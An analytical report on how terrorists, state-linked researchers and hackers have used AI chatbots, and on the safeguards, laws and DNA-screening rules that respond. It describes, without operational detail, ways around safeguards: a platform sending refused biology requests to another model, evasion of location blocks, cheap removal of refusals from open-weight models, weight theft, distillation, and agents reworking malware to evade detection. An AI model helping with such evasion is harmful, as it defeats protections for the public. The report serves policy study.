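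This distribution resembles that of terrorism in general. Guns and bombs account for more than 80 percent of attacks, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. The argument is persuasive about pathogens, which have none of these qualities. The same preference helps explain why Boko Haram adopted a chatbot, which is cheap, accessible and adaptable to almost any task.

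Some specialists think developers have the wrong priorities. GNET (2026) argues that AI companies concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and rogue AI, and give too little weight to how terrorists already use their products. Breaking Defense (2026) published a proposal to give conventional attacks about the same priority as CBRN attacks. The recorded cases support the view that conventional misuse is much more common, but they can't show which threat deserves more effort, because such a short record may not include rare but much deadlier attacks.

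### What a case file cannot show

Police learn about AI use when they get into an attacker's devices or a company gives them its records. Hidden and abandoned plots are missing from the known cases, so the near absence of CBRN cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. It is somewhat better evidence that nobody has succeeded on a large scale, since many deaths from an unusual disease or poison would be hard to overlook. Investigators might still not discover that AI was involved.

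Open-weight models widen this gap, because no company holds a record of the conversations. The known cases mostly involve commercial services such as ChatGPT, which may reflect who keeps records as much as what attackers prefer. Developers' reports of misuse are also limited, because a company can observe only its own systems.

The number of cases can also overstate how much chatbots help attackers. If half of all young adults used a chatbot to look things up (an invented figure), police would find relevant chats for roughly half of young attackers, even if the chatbots had made no difference to any of them. As chatbots replace search engines, such cases will become more common whether or not terrorism becomes easier.

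The hardest question is whether an attack would have happened without AI. An investigator can show that Bartkus asked about explosives in January and attacked in May, but not what he would have built without the answers. Tests by outsiders rarely answer this question. The US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had supplied information useful for planning attacks, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the agency had not measured any advantage over web search.

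Public accounts of most cases report only that a conversation with a chatbot took place. Investigators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing, without the dangerous details, what the attacker already knew, whether the chatbot answered or refused, and whether the finished plan followed its advice. In the Palm Springs case, comparing the bomb with the chat records and with the recipe found at Park's home would show which source Bartkus had relied on.

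### The warning from MI5

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, in some cases with AI-enabled drones. Of the misuses he named, he gave the most weight to AI's potential "to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons". He described this potential as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

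When questioned afterwards, McCallum said that people with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed, and that AI might generate new pathogens. These two dangers correspond closely to Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons. He also said that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since the September 2001 attacks but had not found them easy to get.

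As reported, McCallum gave no names, dates or numbers, and did not explain how much AI had helped the people MI5 caught. He gave an official assurance that cases involving conventional attacks exist, but for bioweapons he offered only a judgement about the future. His admission that the danger had not yet materialised is probably the most informative part of the warning, because he might be expected to know of a serious British plot. It is weaker evidence about plots abroad or ones that MI5 has missed.

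The MI5 chief's emphasis seems to have changed within a year. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were trying AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, but warned against exaggeration and alarmism, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. By his 2026 speech, MI5 had launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). If the centre publishes even anonymous counts of cases by type, outsiders will be able to judge whether new evidence or more capable models explain the change.

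### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Two days after McCallum's speech, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock, Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major one. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

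Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers who keep control of their models can remove hazardous research from the training data, train the models to refuse, screen conversations, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. He thinks using all of these safeguards together makes misuse difficult, though not impossible, and that leaving some out would be a mistake. Open-weight models have few reliable safeguards. Users can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most and upload the altered version for others.

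At that point, distributors become partly responsible. Casper says the largest platform for sharing open models offers about 15,000 that users have altered in this way. Many of those users may only want a model that writes crude fiction or stops lecturing them, but a terrorist can download the same file. He thinks governments should aim to make catastrophes rarer and easier to endure. He doesn't think they can prevent every one, because dangerous capabilities eventually spread.

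Juelich's findings seem to conflict with Casper's confidence in well-protected commercial models, since the former fighters said they had got useful answers from several of them. The most likely explanation is that Casper was describing the best current protection, while the fighters were describing what companies offered between 2023 and 2025.

Casper made several forecasts in the interview that people could check:

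| Forecast | What would count against it | Difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|
| A major attack is likely to involve biology, chemistry or hacking | AI substantially helps a conventional attack that passes 50 casualties first | Deciding how much help makes an attack "AI-enabled" |
| The model will probably be open-weight or a poorly protected closed one | Investigators trace the help to a closed model with strong safeguards | An attack can make safeguards look poor in hindsight |
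| Credible risks exist now or will within a year or two | No clear result | A risk can be real although nothing happens |
| An open-weight model will match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026 | None does on the same tests by then | Few, if independent testers run both |

The first forecast is the most doubtful, given the existing record. Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in single attacks, and its former members say AI helped with explosives and tactics. If an investigation showed that AI had helped substantially with one of the larger attacks, the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack would already have happened, with conventional weapons. The Belfer paper's narrower definition excludes such an attack, so its predictions could come true without covering the kind of misuse with the most evidence.

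The second forecast would be easier to test if an outside body graded the safeguards of leading models before an attack. Investigators could then check the grade of the model involved. If the model was open-weight, they would also have to recover the attacker's computer. The fourth forecast has a date and a measurable result, but it concerns hacking. Casper is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

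## States as weapon makers, thieves of models and customers

Boko Haram's commanders could question a chatbot, but they had no virology institute where they could act on a dangerous answer. Some governments have such institutes, with trained staff and steady funding, so developers worry about states sponsoring weapons programmes. They also worry that states will steal models or misuse services open to the public. Governments are also customers, and the US government can get Claude with fewer restrictions than ordinary users. A defence against a state in one of these roles can be useless in another. Better security against theft, for example, does not stop a military scientist from opening an account under a false name.

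### Weapons programmes and stolen models

Anthropic bases its belief in secret biological weapons programmes on the US State Department's 2025 report on arms-control compliance. In February 2026 its classifiers covered requests for help with known weapons, but not everything a programme working on novel weapons might ask. Anthropic said that wider blocking could slow useful life-science research, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify that loss to society. The main protection against such a programme was therefore that the models were not yet good enough to help it much. By September, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its newest models, most notably Claude Fable 5, restricted a wide range of dual-use biology requests.

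A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes "sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing" from that claim.

This exclusion makes some sense. CB-1 concerns individuals and small groups, and for models at that level Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. A state with its own weapons scientists has little need to steal a chatbot to make a weapon that others made decades ago. For models that could help with novel weapons, Anthropic recommended much stricter security in February, at roughly the fourth of five levels on a RAND scale, which should stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic judged at the time that none of its models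 needed this. Under that recommendation, whether a model reaches CB-2 also determines how well its developer should guard it against states, so the close judgment on Claude Mythos 5 in June mattered for theft as well as misuse.

A stolen model could also reach people other than the thief. Anthropic thinks a version without safeguards is unlikely to become widely available, partly because the thief would have to release it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This reason holds only if Anthropic acts very early, because once many people have copied the file, it is in effect an open-weight model. Anthropic also removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, but concedes a sophisticated attacker with the weights might undo this by training the model further.

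Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, is a cheaper way than theft to get some of the stronger model's abilities. Between February and September 2026 Anthropic detected unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven laboratories in China, the largest by people affiliated with Alibaba. These are companies copying a competitor, not weapons programmes. But Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either, and the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and its claim about biology would be more convincing if an outside laboratory reproduced the result.

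### Five cases in biology

Most of the public evidence on how state-linked researchers use a commercial model comes from a threat report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud and biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons development.

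In all five biological cases, people bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm.

| Case | Institution | Research | Claude's part | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian researchers planning work at a military research institute | Changes that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
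| 2 | A researcher with a credible institutional background | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Drafting a whole grant application | Did not block it |
| 4 | A state-supported research programme | Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Building a database and a design tool | Largely let the work proceed |
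| 5 | A national public research programme | Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Design work and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the application. Anthropic investigated because of the link with a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected laboratories and the authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform. The operator returned within days, and the research continued.

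The classifier worked here, but it mainly limited Claude's contribution. The researchers could still get help elsewhere, so one company's refusals may change the risk very little unless other developers also refuse. The bird flu case is more encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the work, and Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

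The last three cases exposed a different problem, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known, potentially catastrophic weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds. The virus research in the third case explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, and the venom research aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. A filter strict enough to stop both would also block much medical research. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide what the research was for.

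Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had reason to distrust the institutions, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic chose the five cases for being notable, so this search is the best indication of how typical they are. However, the company did not say how many of the projects were worrying, and it published no comparable search of American or European institutes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether these institutions do more dual-use research than virology institutes elsewhere.

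### Did Anthropic find a weapons programme?

None of the published evidence connects the five cases to a weapons programme. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

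Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. That doesn't follow from what Anthropic published. Military institutes also study infections to protect soldiers, and Digi24, a Romanian news site summarising a Guardian article, notes that legitimate laboratories do experiments like those in the bird flu case to prepare for pandemics. Weber may know things about these countries that he can't disclose, but readers have no way to check that.

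Secrecy is also weaker evidence of weapons work than it seems. Anyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to hide their location, whether they are working on vaccines or weapons. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. This is harder to explain by location alone, but people also keep research vague to protect a patent or a lead over rivals.

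Anthropic replies that a lack of visible intent also proves little. It cites the unwitting staff of Biopreparat and argues that sophisticated users can exploit the similarity between harmless and harmful biology. Both points are true, but they also mean that the chat records of an innocent institute and a secret weapons laboratory could look the same. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need other evidence, such as military orders, production too large for any medical purpose, or work on releasing an agent. Governments are better placed than an AI company to collect this evidence.

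Anthropic's conclusion is more restrained than Weber's. Anthropic claims that institutions linked to states it distrusts are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for some of it, but it does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. The cases support this conclusion, although outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of records that only Anthropic and those it shared them with have seen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". Anthropic did act voluntarily, but "blocked" overstates how much the classifiers stopped. In most of the cases, people worked with Claude for some time before Anthropic closed their accounts.

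### What an expert team could gain

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI could help researchers at well-equipped organisations find genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Digi24 reports her view that AI amplifies these researchers' expertise rather than removing the need for it. The five cases fit her description, since all the users were scientists or had access to a scientific institution, and they asked for help with research they could already do in some form.

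Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, is more sceptical in the same article. He considers access to materials one of the most important limits, and thinks AI won't make much difference to someone who already has the materials and facilities. Lentzos agrees that information is only part of the problem, but they differ on how much AI would help an organisation that has everything else. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* suggests why both could be right in different circumstances. AI's value depends on the stage of the work, what the team can already do and how well it can absorb new knowledge, and no team can avoid repeated real-world testing.

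In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics, which could easily replace weeks of work. But if a two-year project spends three months on reading, planning and writing, and the rest in the laboratory, an adviser that did all the paperwork instantly would save three months at most. To save more, it would have to reduce the number of experiments, for instance by picking better candidates to test. Specialists' complaints about the weak ideas of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that by September 2026 the models were better at paperwork than at reducing the number of experiments.

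A state can benefit from another country's AI research without misusing a chatbot. Digi24 reports that scientists at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, trained a model in 2025 to predict how sea-snail toxins act on human cells, which could help in the search for antidotes. Chinese researchers then used the published results to build a tool for designing new toxins, and no classifier on Claude would have affected this. They said the tool was only for developing medicines, but American officials were worried.

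### Conventional weapons in China, Russia and Yemen

Anthropic could be much more definite about conventional weapons, because a request for missile guidance software has fewer innocent explanations. It described three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to develop weapons software or proposals. In the other two, they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence.

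The Yemeni case went furthest towards a working weapon. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen with three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic version. The members used Claude in place of human software engineers, giving several copies different jobs such as coding, research and code checking. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

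Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. It also saw only part of the programme, so it can't tell how much of the work depended on Claude. The cell began with open-source flight software and, by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, had built simulation tools that no longer needed Claude. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell, but Volz thinks it is clear from the context that it means the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. If so, the case is hard to classify as either terrorism or state weapons development, because the Houthis run a territory and an army but few governments recognise them.

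The links to governments vary in the other cases too:

- A China-based user prepared a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.
- A researcher with links to Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The researcher later changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
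- A China-based team of three collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and wrote briefings for senior leaders.
- A group in Russia, probably freelancers and not a state body, worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The group claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.
- A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau looked for ways to buy European goods through third countries, and told superiors that this would evade trade controls.

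The people developing weapons already had relevant expertise and hardware, as Lentzos would expect. But a model can also do software work directly. It can write a guidance program, run it in a simulation and correct it within minutes, while a biologist testing an equally good suggestion may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. This probably explains why the conventional cases include finished software and a rocket launch, and the biological cases consist mostly of documents and designs.

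Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the threat report, gives some idea of the extent of this help. The company asked models to write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. Each model could make 12 launches per trial and improve its program after each one. Claude Opus 5's programs hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 percent of launches, compared with 15 percent for those of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. When the car moved at road speed, the rates fell to 47 percent for Opus 5 and under 2 percent for Kimi K3. No model's programs could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle, and across all nine settings even Opus 5's hit on only 20 percent of launches.

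The tests took place entirely in simulation, so the percentages don't predict what a real drone would do. They are more useful for comparing models, and they suggest that a group limited to open-weight models would have been well behind on this task. That lag may not last. The researcher who built the radar-jamming software was already running a separate model on an internal network, and a consultant who used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service equipped it with local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude, but the installed system kept running.

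### The stronger record in cyber operations

The evidence is better still for hacking. In one Russian case, Anthropic tracked a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments, militaries and defence companies, and found that it had targeted more than 20 organisations. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of its tools, AI agents altered the tool until it was no longer detected. People intervened mostly to refine the instructions.

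Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name security companies use for hackers who Western governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

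In this case, the users' purpose is clear because they stole data from their victims. Other companies can check parts of the account. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on the method the group used to steal data from hotel guests and infect their devices. Anthropic released technical traces of the attacks, which defenders can look for in their own systems. It couldn't release similar evidence for the biological cases without exposing scientists who may have done nothing wrong.

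Even here, the amount of uplift is uncertain. If the attribution is right, these hackers were highly skilled long before they had Claude, and they might have broken into the same organisations without it. The claim that Claude increased the speed and scale of their attacks is more convincing. Each time defenders learned to detect a tool, a person used to have to rebuild it. If agents do the rebuilding, it takes the attacker almost no effort. Anthropic adds that methods it first documented in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign, have since spread to criminals and lone individuals.

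OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. But if Anthropic is right that no company had disclosed biological cases before, there are no others to compare its five with. Other developers may have seen similar activity and not disclosed it, or may not have looked for it, so their silence is not evidence that their models attract no such users. The first case gives them a reason to look, since the platform had been built to pass refused biology requests to a competitor.

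### The government as a licensed customer

Anthropic closes the accounts of foreign military researchers, but it also supplies the US government. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that users of Claude Gov, its product for the government's Secret and Top Secret networks, could work without the classifiers that block dangerous chemistry and biology for everyone else. It was willing to serve every authorised user who wanted access, within its capacity, and noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances.

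Anthropic's reasons concern who can get access to the product. Users need a security clearance, which involves substantial initial vetting and later checks. They can use the product only on isolated, government-approved networks, from places that meet government standards for handling highly sensitive information. These are strong barriers against a terrorist or foreign spy posing as a customer, and much stronger than anything on a public website.

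They are weaker against an insider such as Bruce Ivins, whom the US Department of Justice blamed for the anthrax letters. Very few cleared users would have his skill or any wish to do harm, and most would have no access to a pathogen. Still, Anthropic treats other exempt customers more cautiously. It had granted up to 10,000 exemptions to a large life sciences company and a few hundred in total to other organisations. Since November 2025, it has limited exemptions at large organisations to employees who can show they need one, and it considers whether an organisation's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm. It described no such test of individual need for Claude Gov.

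Anthropic's stated grounds also do not address what the government itself might do. A link to a military institute made a virus project abroad more suspicious, while a link to the American military or intelligence services can be a reason to remove the classifiers. Weber defends the suspicion of foreign military links by arguing that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, so the United States must deny their researchers the best models. Biodefence staff also have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a classifier would block. These are reasonable arguments for treating governments differently, but they depend on a judgement about which governments to trust, which cannot be made by testing a model.

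Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, and her colleagues argued in 2024 that the debate about dangerous uses of AI dwells on hypothetical CBRN misuse, while armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for finding targets. Mistakes in that work can kill civilians. A developer could therefore have a detailed policy on a pandemic that may never happen, but no comparable policy on how a military customer uses its model. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use within weeks of publishing its first framework, which lends the argument some support.

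Anthropic has since confirmed part of the objection through its own tests. It acknowledges that biology and hacking are among the best-studied risks of misuse, although most modern conflict takes place in more conventional areas. It gave models invented social media posts and asked them to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth watching. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical sample, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The same model located outdoor photographs with a typical error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 for the best players of an online geography game, although the players had seen different images. A police state or an elected government with weak oversight of its intelligence services could use these abilities against dissidents.

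Developers can answer that they handle lesser harms in other documents. Anthropic says in its February risk report that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important and addresses them through its usage policy and other research. It has also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Developers can also point to the difference in severity, since a bad targeting decision may kill dozens of people while a pandemic may kill millions.

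This answers the charge of neglecting conventional weapons better than the charge of overlooking customers. The new classifiers restrict the public, and the cases in the threat report concern people Anthropic had never agreed to serve. None of the four categories in the February risk report specifically covers a licensed government that misuses a model, although Anthropic warns there that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within nations as well as between them. The company appears to see a proper role for governments, since it writes that such abilities might be "used to preserve stability and liberty". Whether they are used that way depends on the customer, and the developer may see little of what its model does on isolated government networks. Outsiders could judge Khlaaf's objection better if developers published at least an outline of what government customers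 may do with their models and who checks.

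## Effects on safeguards, laws and priorities

A developer that lists help with bioweapons as a catastrophic risk has to restrict a product that far more people use for medicine than to kill. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have since written similar lists into their rules. Some critics suspect that developers chose this risk because it makes their models look powerful, and that other harms get too little attention as a result.

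### Safeguards and their cost to research

All twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include safeguards on how people use a released model, and eleven include protection for model weights. For biology, the companies mostly rely on classifiers and checks of who is asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

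Protecting the weights hardly affects ordinary scientists, but classifiers can affect them much more. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those fields. This matters little to a student with a textbook question, but a researcher who pays for Fable because Opus 4.8 couldn't solve a problem may be sent back to Opus 4.8.

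Figures on wrongly blocked requests are scarce. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2025, reported that an early version of its classifiers raised refusals in Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The refusal figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If biology made up 1 percent of requests (an invented share) and all the extra refusals fell on it, Claude would have refused an extra 38 percent of biology questions. If the extra refusals were spread evenly across subjects, it would have refused fewer than four more biology questions in every thousand. A refusal rate for biologists alone would show which case is closer to the truth. The 2025 figure can't be used to estimate refusals by Fable, whose restriction is much broader.

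Vetted access eases restrictions for approved scientists but not for anyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI companies to build on drug companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous material. Such procedures suit a large firm with safety officers better than a start-up or a university in a poor country. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that safe access "will necessarily require account and institutional signals" and some retention of data. A laboratory with an unpatented drug may not want another company to keep a record of its questions.

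In return, scientists get more protection against some attackers than others. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report of August 2026. RAND concludes that limits on information and materials may stop individuals with few resources, but that states may get round them. It recommends deterrence against states and better detection against determined attackers in general.

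### Definitions of catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. New York's legislature first passed a version of its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the amended act follows California's definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks but sets no death threshold for them.

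Anthropic has been promoting its own federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale California uses.

| Text | Size of harm | Weapons | Other named risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | CBRN | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
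| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | CBRN | As in California |
| EU code of practice | No figure | CBRN | Loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Biological | Cyberattacks; a model evading its developer's controls |

These texts closely resemble the companies' lists. Amazon also uses "expert-level" to describe the instruction that would cross its threshold. The EU code's CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, and Microsoft describes its Critical level in nearly the same way. Anthropic's draft mentions only biological weapons, the kind of weapon the company ranks first in its own risk analysis. The main difference is that the EU code names manipulation, while OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in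 its main framework.

A poisoning that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law, but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Like the companies' frameworks, though, the law distinguishes between kinds of weapon. If a chatbot helped someone build an ordinary bomb that killed 60 people, the incident would probably fall outside the law's definition, because the weapon isn't CBRN and a person, not the model, carried out the attack. Boko Haram's reported use of AI for explosives would fall outside it for the same reasons.

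SB 53 also takes a position on the baseline, on which the companies disagree. It leaves out information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model these companies build. The baseline therefore includes textbooks but not a rival's chatbot, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous help by pointing to a competitor that gives the same help. This is closer to OpenAI's baseline than to Meta's.

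SB 53 and the EU code differ on how exact a threshold must be. SB 53 lets developers choose their own wording, even a term as loose as "significantly". Signatories to the EU code commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Most company thresholds in 2025 would have had difficulty qualifying as measurable.

### Federal rules on testing and on DNA orders

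On 10 September 2026, the day Anthropic published its five biological cases, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching and disclosing them. He also pointed out that no US government policy requires anyone to evaluate frontier models, or AI models built for biology, for biological risks at the level of national security. Gounder quotes his statement in full.

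He was still right at the federal level in early December. President Trump's order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls. But the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern models that break into systems unexpectedly and do not include biology.

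Two US bills would change developers' obligations. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine whether the model could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author was still rewriting it as of 1 December.

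California already requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk, including CBRN assistance, and to publish summaries of the results, so Gounder's claim that there are "no legal guardrails" is too strong. However, the state doesn't require any particular test. It also sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, far more than developers have typically used for models of DNA or proteins. The law therefore does little to address Inglesby's point about biological models. Bettelheim and Owens cite a group of university researchers who found that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

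Outside testing happens anyway, on the companies' terms. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys, and to give some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit to tests and fix what the testers find. SecureBio does this kind of testing for a living, so it would benefit, but its description of the present arrangement matches Inglesby's. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, also considers voluntary safeguards insufficient. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. The government has some power to intervene without a testing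 rule. CNA reports that in June the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Concern about AI has had a more definite legal effect on the companies that sell synthetic DNA. On 5 November the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the enforcing agency would have enough money.

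The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend it to them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only within the United States and that DNA synthesis is only one way to obtain a dangerous organism. She would also put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics as well.

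### The companies' motives

Combs reports in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that AI companies have been accused of creating panic to show off the power of their models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a joint letter on bioweapons warning that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. The suspicion is understandable, because the same claim could make the models more attractive to drug companies.

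What AI companies lobby for and spend money on is better evidence of their sincerity than their warnings, which a cynical company might write too. In the June letter, AI executives asked Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* supports the idea and says the burden would fall mainly on those suppliers, with very little falling on AI developers. A cynic can fairly note that the executives were asking for regulation of another industry. Critics of compulsory screening worry about costs for biotechnology start-ups. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the costs are worth bearing, according to VnEconomy's *Hàng loạt CEO AI kêu gọi luật chống lại vũ khí*.

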